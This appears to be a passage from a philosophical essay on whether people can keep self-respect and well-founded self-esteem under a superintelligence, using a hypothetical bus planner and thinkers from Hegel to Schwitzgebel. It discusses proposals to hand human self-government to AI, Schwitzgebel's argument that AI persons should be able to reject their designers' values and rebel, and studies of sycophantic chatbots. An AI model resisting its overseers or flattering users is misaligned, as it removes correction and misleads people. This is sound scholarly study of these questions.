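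Honneth distinguishes ideological from justified recognition by what follows the praise. Someone who recognizes others promises them a certain status, and institutions may have to change before they can live accordingly. When recognition is ideological, these changes don't happen. His main modern example is a company that addresses its workers as entrepreneurs in charge of their own careers but doesn't provide the conditions they would need to act like entrepreneurs. If the superintelligence called Mara its partner in planning, but no objection of hers could ever change a plan, it would fail Honneth's test. She could discover this without knowing its motives.

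The test would miss some cases, because people who praise submission may deliver what they promise. A woman whose husband admires how she runs the house may have enough money to run it well. Laitinen (2021), in *On the Ambivalence of Recognition*, accepts that such esteem can be fully adequate because it responds correctly to what she contributes, though it may also help to keep her in a subordinate role. He allows that she may be wise to accept the role if her other options are worse, because it can bring her meaningful relationships and a place in the community.

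Laitinen can say this because, on his account, recognition is adequate when it fits the person, whatever its effects. He imagines a woman whose brother has committed a terrible crime. She tells him that she will turn him in unless he confesses. In doing so she respects him as a responsible adult, even though he will suffer for it and their relationship may suffer too. Even fully deserved fame can likewise make someone miserable.

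Laitinen argues that domination always involves disrespect, because it conflicts with people's equal standing. Suppose a society assigned people to a ruling caste or a serving caste according to merit. Even if the examiners judged everyone's merits perfectly, the society should not have castes at all.

Laitinen notes that someone may give esteem in good faith without realising that domination is going on or having any control over it. This excuses Mara's colleagues when they praise her work, but not the superintelligence, which holds the unchecked power and presumably knows it. The superintelligence might have an excuse if it couldn't give up that power, but it would then owe her at least the restraint Weil described.

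His account also makes it harder to defend a benevolent ruler by pointing to its results. Respecting people sometimes means accepting a worse outcome, so the superintelligence might have to let the town keep a slower bus service that the residents had chosen.

### The argument over handing over control

In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued about whether better results would justify giving up self-government. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, think humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems and in many cases should. Mills says they reason that refusing becomes irrational, or even unethical, once AI can demonstrably prevent disasters or cure diseases better than people can. Elon Musk repeated his prediction that humans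 would become "like pet Labradors". Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had often advocated human control of AI and that Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. In *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Castro (2026) reported for Newsweek that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender free will. He said that neither efficiency nor security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". He also distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report.

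Amodei's distinction fits Pettit's account well. A machine that drives Mara to work doesn't dominate her if she can take back the wheel and the law controls what the machine may do. But many tasks together can amount to government. Mills points to a 2024 essay in which Amodei suggested one possible future economy where AI systems might distribute resources according to what they thought it made sense to reward in humans. Amodei added that their standards could derive from human values, but such a system would still be doing much of what a government does.

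Many people in the industry may think it is already too late to choose. In October, OpenAI executive Dean Ball described a "silent consensus" that AI will replace humans as the driving force behind society. He said people share this view because they think the change is inevitable, not because they think it is good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) asks where the consent of most of humanity would come in. She quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who would rather let a godlike AI choose its own direction and humanity's, provided people were first satisfied that it was fully aligned, meaning that it had the aims they wanted it to have.

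A vote would be better than a handover that nobody had agreed to, and it would meet Pufendorf's condition that people consent to a superior's direction. But a vote can give a ruler authority without leaving the voters any standing against it afterwards. John Stuart Mill argued that nobody can sell himself into slavery in the name of freedom, because he would give up all his later freedom in a single act. Mara's town could vote to let the superintelligence run the buses, and vote four years later to take them back. If the superintelligence could ignore the second vote, the first would have bound Mara for good, along with the neighbours who voted against it and the children too young to vote.

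## Can people gain self-respect from a superior's regard?

Suppose Mara's town has voted to give up its say over the buses permanently. She can no longer stop the depot from closing, but the superintelligence still praises her routes. Its praise could support her self-esteem if she learns something about the routes from it. It is less clear that praise could support her self-respect, because someone who hears compliments every day may still believe that she has no right to object to anything.

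### When praise is evidence of merit

Self-esteem can be accurate or mistaken, so praise should raise it only as far as the praise is evidence of good work. Praise is evidence only if the judge can tell good work from bad and would have kept quiet, or complained, if the work had been worse. The judge must also apply a standard that the person shares. If the superintelligence admires Mara's route because it saves fuel, but she designed it to get old people to the clinic, she hasn't learned whether she succeeded.

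This last condition is easy to forget when the judge is kind. Suppose Mara thinks her new route is equally likely to be good or bad. The superintelligence praises 95% of good routes, but it also praises 90% of bad ones to spare people's feelings. Out of 200 routes, half of them good, it would praise 95 good ones and 90 bad ones. A praised route is therefore good in 95 out of 185 cases, or about 51%, so Mara learns almost nothing from its praise. If it praised only 20% of bad routes, 95 of the 115 it praised would be good, and she could be about 83% confident in hers. The superintelligence may know exactly which routes are bad in both cases, and differ only in how often it is willing to praise them.

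Mara would learn more from the kind judge's silence than from its praise. The judge would say nothing about 5 of the good routes and 10 of the bad ones, so a route it passed over would have only a one in three chance of being good. Someone living with such a judge might barely notice the compliments and lie awake after the one day without any. If ten independent, equally lenient judges all praised a route, the chance that it was good could rise to about 63%, but one judge repeating its praise ten times would add almost nothing.

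Mara therefore has to know how the superintelligence responds to bad work before she can tell how much its praise is worth. She could look up what it said about routes that later failed. She could also submit a route she knew was hopeless, though the superintelligence might well realize she was testing it. How often actual AI systems praise bad work depends on how companies train them, but the same arithmetic applies to any judge.

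### Newton and the ape

Even a strict judge's praise may mean only that the work is good for a beginner, or for a human. Alexander Pope imagined praise of this sort in his 1730s poem *An Essay on Man*. In the poem, "Superior Beings" watch Isaac Newton explain the laws of nature, marvel that an earthly creature could be so wise, and show him "as we show an Ape."

Pope was attacking human pride, and he doesn't suggest the superior beings did anything wrong. In the next lines he asks whether Newton, who could describe the paths of the planets, could describe a single movement of his own soul. The beings' judgement also seems correct, since Newton was remarkable for an earthly creature and they were in a good position to say so.

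Judging people by what is usual for their kind isn't always an insult. A violin teacher can sincerely admire a nine-year-old's playing, and the child will be pleased because she also compares herself with other nine-year-olds. People respect a flyweight boxing champion even though a heavyweight could beat him. Sometimes, though, the admirer is merely surprised. Samuel Johnson notoriously compared a woman preaching to a dog walking on its hind legs, saying that it isn't done well but people are surprised that it happens at all.

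A showman can tell a clever ape from a dull one, so his enthusiasm may be good evidence of the ape's ability, but he has no interest in what the ape was trying to do. Pope's beings put Newton on display, but Pope doesn't describe them checking his calculations or telling him where he went wrong. In *Respect for Humanity*, the American philosopher Thomas Hill calls contempt "a deep dismissal", a signal that conversation is over, and contrasts it with furious argument. Amusement is friendlier, but it can end a conversation just as firmly.

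This gives Mara a rough way to distinguish esteem from amusement. She could tell the superintelligence that it has praised the wrong part of her route, and see whether it responds to her reasons. If it only finds her objection charming, she is in Newton's position. The test isn't foolproof, because the superintelligence might argue with her for fun, as an adult might prolong a chess game with a child when he could already have won.

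### Work that a machine does better

Even if the superintelligence's praise is informative and its interest is genuine, Mara may wonder what there is to admire in a route it could have improved in a second.

Mathematicians began to face this problem in 2026. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, report that AI models can produce a decent and sometimes excellent result within an hour, with little or no human help. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026) reports that in November the number theorist Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, after working with the company's model Claude for about six weeks. A month earlier, the mathematician Terence Tao had guessed that people and AI would prove it around 2050. A computer has checked the proof, which is about 17 million lines of code, but people had not had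 time to understand it when it appeared. At almost the same time, an Italian mathematician who had worked alone on the hypothesis for nearly twelve years rushed out his own unfinished manuscript.

Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), in *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers in September and early October. About 70% said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months. Romero (2026), in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*, reports from the survey's charts that 77% felt less motivated to do research and 10% felt more motivated. If AI solved a problem they were working on, 86 respondents would be "very unhappy" and 6 "very happy".

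Some of the written answers directly address self-esteem. One respondent worried that AI had "cheapened" papers that had taken countless hours, because a machine could probably now produce many of them from one request. Another had written up several proofs that AI discovered and called the papers "good for my CV, but I am not proud of them".

The lack of pride in the AI's proofs makes sense, since the AI did the hard part. The worry about older papers is harder to justify. A proof that took a year to find in 2022 shows the same skill and patience now as it did then. People still admire chess grandmasters, even though computers have been stronger than the world champion since around the turn of the century.

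But chess is a contest, whereas people admire a proof partly because it adds to what everyone knows. This part of the esteem is more vulnerable, because if a machine can find the theorem in an hour, the author gave the world little more than a few extra years to use it. The chess example shows only that esteem for skill can outlast a stronger machine, and esteem for a contribution may not.

AI has also made papers worse evidence of skill. One respondent asked how future hiring committees would recognise talent if AI could replicate a candidate's papers, and another called publishing "as good as a random coin flip". They have the same difficulty as Mara has with the kind judge. If weak mathematicians can publish good papers almost as often as strong ones, a good paper is weak evidence of its author's skill. Etingof and Gerovitch propose that committees rely more on talks, discussion and oral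 examinations, where weak candidates are more likely to struggle.

They also want mathematicians to care less about who proved something first, and more about understanding, judgement and communication. Judgement may not be a safe basis for esteem, since Etingof and Gerovitch accept that AI may eventually become better at choosing questions too. Understanding is safer, because a machine can't understand a proof for someone, just as it can't exercise for them. One respondent felt fairly relaxed about AI for this reason, saying that pushing back the frontier had been exciting but the point was always to know the answer.

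An established reputation makes it easier to be relaxed about AI. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, Baker (2026) calls AI "a fantastic tool" for him at this stage in his career. The survey's respondents have most of their careers ahead of them, and 76% expected AI to make it harder to get a permanent academic job, so it is hard to know how much of their unhappiness comes from injured self-esteem rather than worry about work. Brandenberger and colleagues describe the survey as an informal temperature check, and they did not ask whether praise from AI would make up for being outdone by it.

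The superintelligence's regard might give Mara some self-respect. It could honestly admire how she got a bus round the one-way bridge without help, and it would know better than anyone how difficult that was for her. But it couldn't honestly say that the town would have lacked a good route without her. Honneth ties esteem to what people contribute to shared aims, and by that measure her route might even leave the town worse off, if passengers wait three minutes longer than they would with the superintelligence's route.

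### Servility

A person with plenty of well-founded self-esteem may still lack self-respect. In *Servility and self-respect*, Hill (2012) asks why servility can seem as much a vice as arrogance. The essay first appeared in *Women's Liberation*, a 1973 special issue of the philosophy journal *The Monist*. His examples include an "Uncle Tom", a black man who habitually defers to white people, and a wife who puts her husband's wishes before her own in everything. They seem to sacrifice only their own interests, so it is hard to see what anyone else could complain about.

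Hill answers that they fail to understand or properly value their own moral rights. The wife may not realise that she has the same basic rights as her husband, or she may realise it but not think it matters much. According to Stark's summary in *The Rationality of Valuing Oneself* (1997), Hill holds that this failure violates a duty to oneself. Readers who doubt that people can owe duties to themselves could still accept that the wife is mistaken about her standing, and that her mistake makes it easy for others to take advantage of her.

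A servile person can be happy and well treated. The wife's husband may adore her, praise her to all his friends and buy her whatever she mentions. She may be an excellent cook and know it. None of this corrects her mistake, and his generosity may keep her from ever discovering it. Mara could likewise enjoy the superintelligence's praise, rightly believe that she deserves it, and still think it would be absurd for someone like her to complain about the depot.

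Another of Hill's examples is a man so aware of his own failings that he never stands up for himself. He seems to think that people have to earn the right to object, and that he hasn't earned it. If the superintelligence convinced him that he was a gifted planner, he might begin to speak up. But the praise wouldn't correct his mistaken belief that the right has to be earned, and he would fall silent again as soon as his work got worse.

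Deference isn't always servile. Mara may follow the superintelligence's advice about nearly everything because it is nearly always good, while knowing that she is free to ignore it. An employee who doesn't object to an insult because she can't afford to lose her job may know exactly what she is owed. Robin Dillon, in *What's a Woman Worth?*, describes the self-respect at issue as including an unwillingness to stand for violations of one's rights, and the employee may have that unwillingness even though she has no choice but to put up with the insult.

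A superior could therefore do more for Mara's self-respect by answering her complaints than by praising her. Suppose the superintelligence wrongly docks a day's pay and she objects. It could compliment her on how clearly she put her case, or it could pay her and apologise, as it would for someone who had put the case badly. In the second response it treats the money as hers, and a person who is treated this way often enough may come to expect it.

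Even so, the resulting confidence might be another form of obedience. A husband could tell his deferential wife to stand up for herself, and she might do it to please him. Neither of them could be sure she had changed until she opposed him over something he badly wanted, and still thought she was entitled to do so after he became angry. Similarly, the superintelligence's regard could help cause Mara's self-respect, but that self-respect isn't secure if she would lose it as soon as the superintelligence disapproved of her.

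### Kierkegaard and the self before God

Religious writers have long disagreed about how living before a vastly superior being affects people. The Danish philosopher Søren Kierkegaard, in *The Sickness Unto Death* (1849), thinks it can make a person more of a self, because what kind of self someone is depends on what he measures himself against. A herdsman who is a self only in the sight of his cows is a very low self, and so is a ruler who is a self only in the sight of slaves, because both lack a measure. Hanson and Krishek, in *Kierkegaard's The Sickness Unto Death*, see an unmistakable reference here to Hegel's master and servant. For Kierkegaard, a child measures himself against his parents, and an adult against the state. A person conscious of existing before God measures himself against God, and this gives the self "an infinite accent".

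Having God as a measure makes a person's failures more serious, because every sin is a sin before God, but it also gives each person an importance that does not depend on rank. A serving-maid, a barber or a minister of state can talk to God at any moment and be sure of being heard. In an interview with Isaac Fried, the Kierkegaard scholar Jamie Aroosi contrasts this with Hegel's view of recognition. On Aroosi's reading, Hegel thinks people learn who they are from a society that describes them truly, while Kierkegaard thinks a person could accept a true description merely because everyone else did. Kierkegaard instead thinks people come to know themselves by being loved, which gives them the courage to stop hiding.

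Kierkegaard expects many people to find God's interest in them incredible. He imagines the mightiest of emperors sending for a day-labourer. The labourer could make sense of a small favour, but the emperor wants him as a son-in-law. He suspects that the emperor is making a fool of him and fears, in effect, that he is Pope's Newton. He can wait to see whether the wedding happens, just as Mara could find out whether a superintelligence that called her its partner ever let her decide anything. According to Kierkegaard, a believer has no external proof of this kind and needs "humble courage".

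A superintelligence could listen to every barber in the country at once, and it might make lonely people feel that somebody took them seriously. It is less suited to being the measure by which they judge themselves. Kierkegaard says that a self's measure is also its goal, and the Danish word for a measuring-rod, *Maalestok*, contains the word for a goal, *Maal*. A Christian can take God's goodness as a goal, but Mara hasn't failed by not thinking a million times faster, nor should she try to.

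She might instead measure herself by the superintelligence's honesty or patience, if it had those virtues, as she might by an admirable aunt's. But the superintelligence isn't perfect, so she would need another standard to decide which of its traits to copy, and that standard would be her real measure. A believer doesn't have this problem with God, because he thinks God has no faults.

Kierkegaard also warns against thinking of God as something external, like a policeman, and a superintelligence that runs the police is external in this way. Someone who lives before God can think that the emperor is wrong and that a higher judge knows it. But the superintelligence is Mara's emperor, so its regard can't make her independent of it in this way. The superintelligence resembles the herdsman among his cows more than anyone else in her country does, because it may have nobody to measure itself against.

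### Giving thanks for one's own work

Hegel had been more suspicious of this kind of relationship. After the story of the master and servant in *The Phenomenology of Mind*, he describes the unhappy consciousness, a person who thinks of himself as changeable and unimportant and places everything essential in an unchanging being beyond him. He longs for this being and feels certain that it recognises him, but he can never reach it. He regards his abilities as a gift from the being, so he can't take satisfaction in his work and "gives thanks" instead. Eventually he hands over his decisions, and the guilt for his actions, to an adviser who claims to be in touch with the unchanging being, and Hegel says that he has now turned himself into a "thing".

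Hegel points out that a person who gives thanks still plays an active part. He wanted, worked and enjoyed the results, and thanking is also something he does. He gives up more than he gets, because the unchanging being parts only with something superficial, while he renounces his own action. His humility depends on not noticing how much of this is his own doing.

One respondent to the mathematics survey suspected colleagues of something similar. This person found AI useless for original research and thought that mathematicians who credited it were just playing down their own contributions. That can't be the general explanation, since AI now produces good results with little or no human help. But another respondent said it was sometimes hard to tell whether an idea came from the AI or arose while discussing the problem with it. A mathematician who always credited the AI in such cases would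 sometimes be crediting it with her own ideas.

Hegel thinks that the unchanging being is the person's own nature, which he has failed to recognise as his. But a superintelligence is a separate thing, and it may actually have done the work. If it found the error in Mara's timetable, she is right to thank it for that. She would resemble the unhappy consciousness if she also thanked it for the route around the bridge, which she had worked out herself.

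Hegel's adviser is closer to Mara's situation. A superintelligence would always be available and usually be right, so she would have a better reason to hand over her decisions than the unhappy consciousness ever had. Taking good advice doesn't turn anyone into a thing, and a patient who accepts a doctor's recommendation has still decided to accept it. Hegel's remark about guilt suggests where the line between taking advice and becoming a thing might be. If Mara followed the superintelligence's advice to cancel the night bus and somebody was stranded, she could say she had made a mistake. If she felt the outcome had nothing to do with her, she would have given up responsibility for the decision as well as the work of making it.

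### Feuerbach's exchange

Ludwig Feuerbach, a German philosopher who had studied under Hegel, developed a general theory of this kind of self-denial. In *The Essence of Christianity* (1841), he argues that God is human nature, freed from the limits of individual people and mistaken for another being. If birds had a god, he says, it would have wings. He writes that "in order to enrich God, man must become poor." People attribute the qualities they value most, such as wisdom and goodness, to God, and then regard themselves as ignorant and wicked.

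Feuerbach thinks people still enjoy in God what they deny themselves. Monks who gave up women, for example, had the Virgin Mary. The God he describes also cares above all about whether people are good and happy. So although religion appears to humiliate people, it secretly makes them the purpose of the universe.

*Feuerbach's inversion* (First Things, 2006) gives a Christian answer, that the gospel is about a God who became poor so that people might be rich. This is a good account of what Christianity teaches, but believers may not see themselves as their doctrine says they should. A little evidence comes from Schoenfeld (1987), who found, according to the *Encyclopedia of Religion and Society*, that people who attribute a good quality to God do not automatically attribute bad qualities to humans. This counts against a strict exchange, in which whatever God gains people must lose, though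 some believers may still think of themselves that way.

A strict exchange is even less plausible with a superintelligence. Its abilities are real, and they don't diminish anyone else's, because there is no fixed supply of mathematical talent for people and machines to divide. In another respect, Feuerbach's theory fits a machine better than it fits God as believers understand him, because people did make the machine. One survey respondent noted that AI models learn from human research and saw no reason not to credit their achievements to humans. This goes too far, since parents can't take credit for theorems their daughter proves. But it is a reasonable answer to anyone who concludes from a machine's success that humans never achieved much.

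Feuerbach adds that a being with a completely different nature "does not concern me". He means that God's holiness can shame people only because they already have some idea of holiness as a standard for themselves. If a superintelligence judged people by standards that had nothing in common with theirs, Mara would have no reason to be hurt by its contempt or pleased by its praise.

People might still lose skills they stop using. One survey respondent admitted to asking AI to explain the arguments in papers instead of working through them, and felt that this was "making me stupider" because the struggle was harder each time. This is one person's impression, but it is plausible for any skill that needs practice. Mara's self-respect could survive the loss of her skill, because nobody has to be good at timetables to have standing. Her self-esteem would be less secure, because if she stopped planning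 routes while the superintelligence kept praising her eye for a good one, she would gradually lose the ability to tell whether the praise was accurate.

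## Does it matter that a machine was trained to regard people well?

Mara has good reason to check whether the superintelligence's praise is accurate. She might also wonder whether a machine can praise anyone, or whether it only produces the sort of sentence people write when they admire something. And if it does have attitudes, whoever trained it may have trained it to like her.

### Can a machine recognise anyone?

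Many theorists think recognition needs a self-conscious mind on each side. Magee (2026), in *Geist in the Machine*, calls recognition between a person and an AI "oxymoronic" in Hegel's sense, because Hegel was describing a meeting of two self-consciousnesses. Ikäheimo, in *Robots and recognition*, holds that recognition between subjects is fundamental to the kind of mind people have, though he allows that robots might be suitable objects of recognition in other senses. Higgins, in *Inside the Canny Valley*, holds that people become aware of their own autonomy by challenging each other's. On that account, a machine that agreed with everything would be a poor partner in recognition even if it were conscious.

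The education researchers Thomas Corbin, Gene Flenady and Joanna Tai apply the idea to marking. In HERDSA's *Why We Still Need Teachers*, they accept that AI can give students useful corrections at any hour, but argue that it can't acknowledge a student's effort because it can't make an effort or be vulnerable itself. This seems roughly right. A teacher who always found spelling easy can appreciate a dyslexic pupil's work because she has struggled with other things. A machine that had never struggled with anything might know how long the essay took but not what it was like to write it.

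The philosopher Nolen Gertz requires less for recognition. *Towards (Unilateral) Recognition of “the Technological Other”* (Juchniewicz, 2024) describes Gertz's 2018 argument, which starts from the first meeting in Hegel's story, when the other only has to appear conscious. Gertz admits that relying on appearances is "a seemingly illicit move", but he thinks people learn more from recognition about who they are than about who the other is. His main example is the American soldiers in Iraq who worked with bomb-disposal robots. They gave robots names and badges, held funerals for some, and might risk their lives to rescue one. Gertz calls this solidarity. The robot does a soldier's job, so a soldier who sees the army treat it as replaceable learns something about how the army sees him.

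Juchniewicz doubts this explanation. A cash machine does a bank clerk's job, but hardly anyone would risk their life for one. She thinks the soldiers respond to the robot's vulnerability and resistance, since an enemy can destroy it, but only by using violence. Building on Laitinen's idea of adequate regard, she proposes a one-sided model in which a person can recognise a machine or a machine can recognise a person, but never both at once. For example, a machine might respond to somebody's needs without requiring anyone to respect its need for electricity.

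Gertz is right that appearances can start the process, since people have only appearances to judge each other by. But in mutual recognition each party knows that the other recognises it, and nobody can know something that is false. If the superintelligence only seemed conscious, Mara would be like someone who feels fully acknowledged by people who are humouring her.

The one-sided model avoids this problem, but Juchniewicz follows the philosopher Rosalie Waelen in stressing a technology's effect on how people see themselves. A bathroom scale can change how a man sees himself without having any regard for him. *Do you feel like (A)I feel?* makes the related point that a parent's empathy has value for a child whether or not the child believes in it. Laitinen's own condition, that a recogniser must respond to features that matter, is a better test than the effect on self-image. A machine would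 come closer to meeting this condition if it treated justified complaints differently from unjustified ones.

Consciousness may also matter less for standing than for love. When a court upholds a tenant's claim, she gets her deposit back even though the court as an institution feels nothing and the judge may be thinking about something else. If the superintelligence stopped a closure whenever Mara raised a sound objection, she would likewise have an effective say, whether or not it was conscious. But a court is made up of people who can understand a complaint and be blamed, while a machine without a mind might contain nobody to blame. Such a machine certainly couldn't love Mara, because something that cares about nothing can't care about her happiness for her own sake.

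Engineers can already produce some of the behaviour. Magee instructed AI tutors to treat the learner as an autonomous subject, and their teaching scores rose by between 1.34 and 1.92 standard deviations across three models, a very large improvement. However, language models also played the learners and awarded the scores, so the result does not show whether a student would feel recognised or would actually be recognised.

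Brinck and Balkenius (2018), in *Mutual Recognition in Human-Robot Interaction*, worry about robots that win people over with smiles and eye contact. They argue that such robots invite users into an emotional relationship that the robots can't take part in, and that this can damage a user's self-confidence, self-respect or self-esteem. They blame the designers rather than the robots. They would prefer a robot that adapts to its partner's movements as the two carry something together, and doesn't need to make anyone fond of it.

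### The dilemma

If engineers trained the superintelligence by rewarding it for speaking well of people, people would seem to be in the same position as Hegel's master, who got no satisfaction from the recognition of a servant who depended on him. If the engineers instead left it free to think badly of people, its good opinion would mean more. But people couldn't count on keeping that good opinion, and losing it could be dangerous because the superintelligence runs the hospitals.

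The first half of this dilemma looks weaker because human affection also has outside causes. Natural selection favoured ancestors who cared for their babies, yet we don't conclude that a mother's love is fake. People also learn from parents and teachers whom to admire. If an outside cause were enough to make regard worthless, all human regard would be worthless too.

The cases still differ, because the baby didn't design its mother, whereas the people who trained the superintelligence belong to the group it admires. They resemble a rich man who founds a literary prize, writes the rules and then wins it. The judges may have applied his rules honestly, but he would be foolish to take much pride in the result. Jean-Paul Sartre made a similar point about love. He thought the story of Tristan and Isolde becomes less interesting if a potion explains their passion, because a lover wants to be loved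 freely.

Built affection may have worth even if it could have gone to anyone. In *David’s Need for Mutual Recognition*, Manninen and Manninen believe that David, the robot child in Steven Spielberg's film *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, really loves his mother, although his makers built him to love whomever he imprints on. He would have loved another woman if she had taken him home, but a human baby also becomes attached to whoever looks after it, and few parents are insulted by this.

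For esteem, a better reply is that a trained judge can still track merit. A music examiner learns by marking recordings and comparing her marks with those of experienced examiners. This training makes her opinion worth having because her marks come to follow the playing more closely. But the effect of training depends on what it rewards. A system that engineers reward for judging bus routes accurately may become an excellent judge of them. One that they reward for pleasing people will also praise good routes, and will differ from the first mainly by praising bad ones too.

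It also matters whether the dependence continues. Hegel's servant answers to his master every day, whereas the examiner's teachers can't directly change how she judges after she qualifies. Today's chatbots are more like the servant. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), researchers instructed an eager-to-please assistant to agree with users even if it had doubts, back down if they objected and never say they were wrong. A company that can make an assistant flatter people with a few lines of text can make it stop just as easily. If nobody could adjust Mara's superintelligence in this way, its good opinion of her would be more its own, but nobody could correct its mistakes either.

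The second half of the dilemma confuses the freedom to dislike a bad route with the freedom to stop respecting Mara. The superintelligence can have the first without depriving her of anything she is entitled to, but she gains nothing if it also has the second. People don't think less of a judge because he could never bring himself to take a bribe. Nobody admires a turnstile for being unable to take one, but the judge is reliable because he understands why bribes are wrong. A superintelligence could be reliable in the same way if training had taught it why Mara's objections count.

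It may be hard to tell from the outside whether training has produced a machine that understands a rule or one that follows it mechanically, since both behave the same way in familiar cases. New cases would reveal more. For example, a judge who understands the rule against bribes will also turn down a holiday or a job for his nephew, even if nobody ever warned him about those.

### A servant who could not refuse

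Human upbringing differs from most training because it leaves children able to reject what they have learned. *Against Designing "Safe" and "Aligned" AI Persons (Even If They're Happy)* (Schwitzgebel, 2025) argues that some machines should have this freedom too. Its main example is Klara, the narrator of Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, an "Artificial Friend" built to devote herself to a girl called Josie. Klara is intelligent and content, and she would gladly give her life to improve Josie's even modestly. Schwitzgebel calls creating her an atrocity, because her makers gave her the intellect to value herself as an equal but not the emotional capacity to do so.

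His argument concerns AI persons, meaning systems that deserve the kind of moral consideration humans do. He calls a system "safe" if people can rely on it not to act against human interests, and "aligned" if its goals match human goals. The argument then runs:

1. Safe and aligned systems can't reject their designers' values and rebel against oppression.
2. Any AI person should be able to do this.
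3. So no AI person should be safe and aligned.

The second premise rests on the value of self-respect. Schwitzgebel imagines someone who sees a train full of passengers in a mirror and doesn't realise that she is one of them. If she thinks all the passengers deserve respect, it would be strange to make an exception for herself once she recognises her reflection. This is a good reason for a person to respect herself, but it supports a right to rebel only if self-respect includes a readiness to resist serious mistreatment. That seems plausible and fits what Hill says about servility.

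One might object that plenty of people enjoy serving others. Schwitzgebel describes Cam, a man of sixty who has cleaned up in a university cafeteria since the 1980s because he likes the job and the life that goes with it. Cam follows reasonable instructions, but he wouldn't give up his motorcycle just because somebody else wanted it. He also had a childhood when he could question his parents' values. Schwitzgebel thinks AI persons should have a long period like this before they commit to serving anyone.

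Schwitzgebel is mainly concerned with what Klara's makers owe her and doesn't ask what her devotion is worth to Josie, but the comparison with Cam suggests an answer. Cam often stops professors for a short talk about ideas, and a professor can be pleased that he wanted to. Klara might enjoy talking to Josie just as much, but she could never tell Josie that she was asking too much. Klara's devotion could comfort Josie, and even be love, without being the kind of recognition that one independent person gives another.

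The first premise is easier to resist. A good neighbour would fight anyone who tried to enslave him, and people can still count on him not to burgle their houses. A machine might likewise have interests of its own, refuse to put up with abuse and reliably respect everybody's rights. Schwitzgebel would reply that such a machine isn't fully safe or aligned. By his standard, a fully aligned system would have to be willing to die to spare a human a 5% risk of death, if the human preferred that. So his argument rules out complete devotion but not reliable respect for people's rights.

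There is less room if the machine is a superintelligence. If a neighbour wrongly decides that people are oppressing him, they can call the police, but Mara's town would have nobody to call if the superintelligence decided the same. Schwitzgebel allows for exceptions, such as creating one safe and aligned superintelligent person if this were the only way to save humanity. Otherwise, he says, people should build safe and aligned systems only if they know that these are not persons. If they followed this advice, and the superintelligence that governed Mara was not a person because it had no consciousness, it could deal fairly with her complaints but never be fond of her.

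### Praise and sympathy from computers

People responded to praise from computers long before computers could hold a conversation. In *Silicon sycophants*, Fogg and Nass (1997) had 41 people work on a task with a computer that gave each of them sincere praise, flattery or neutral feedback. The flattered group felt better, rated their own performance more highly and liked the computer more than the neutral group did, even though they knew the compliments had nothing to do with how well they had done. Sincere praise had similar effects, but with only about 14 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference between sincere praise and flattery.

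In *AI's Honey Trap*, Mishra (2024) revisits an experiment he published in 2006 on how computer praise affects people's view of their own ability. When a teacher lavishly praises a pupil for solving an easy problem, the pupil may infer that the teacher thinks he is slow. But Mishra's participants tended to take a computer's praise at face value. They apparently didn't ask what the computer must think of them, so in Newton's place they would not have felt embarrassed in front of the superior beings.

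Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard*, asked people to describe a complicated situation in their lives. Each received a reply from either another participant or Microsoft's Bing Chat. The researchers told some people that the reply came from a human and others that it came from AI, regardless of who had written it. In all, 456 people then rated the replies.

cjleelab's *실험 & 통계 분석 실습*, a Korean statistics exercise, reanalyses the data. Who wrote the reply explained about 4% of the variation in how far people felt heard, and the label explained about 6%. On a seven-point scale, this is roughly 0.6 of a point in favour of replies that AI wrote and 0.7 of a point against replies with an AI label. The two effects nearly cancel out, so people felt about equally heard by an AI and by a human when the labels were honest. The label mattered more for how connected they felt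 to whoever had replied, where it explained about 8% of the variation. The human replies came from strangers on a research website, so the experiment doesn't compare AI with a friend.

*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* reports four experiments in which 556 participants rated AI replies as more compassionate than human ones, even when they knew which were which. But the participants were judging replies to other people's troubles, and they may have found a machine's sympathy easier to admire because they didn't need it themselves.

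Rubin and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of the label in nine studies with more than 6,000 participants. AI generated the replies, but the researchers told some participants that a human had written them. According to *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, participants in these studies found replies more empathetic when they thought a human was responsible, and less so the more they suspected that the human had used AI to edit them. That paper's own participants tended to choose a human when offered a choice of where to get empathy, although they rated the AI's empathy more highly.

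This preference might be a prejudice against machines. Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) note that people think AI can't feel or care, and that feeling and caring make support from others effective. They add that earlier studies disagree about whether AI's support feels empty. But the preference could be reasonable. A letter from a person shows that the writer spent part of an afternoon on someone else's problems. A superintelligence could write a million such letters in a second, so Mara would learn much less about its priorities from receiving one.

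### Flattering chatbots

Researchers have more recently studied chatbots that take the user's side too readily. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues found that AI models affirmed people's actions 47% more than humans did when answering general requests for advice. On an online forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, the models sided with the poster in 51% of the sampled cases where human readers had blamed the poster. But strangers on a forum may well be harsher than most people's friends, so this comparison may exaggerate how lenient the models are.

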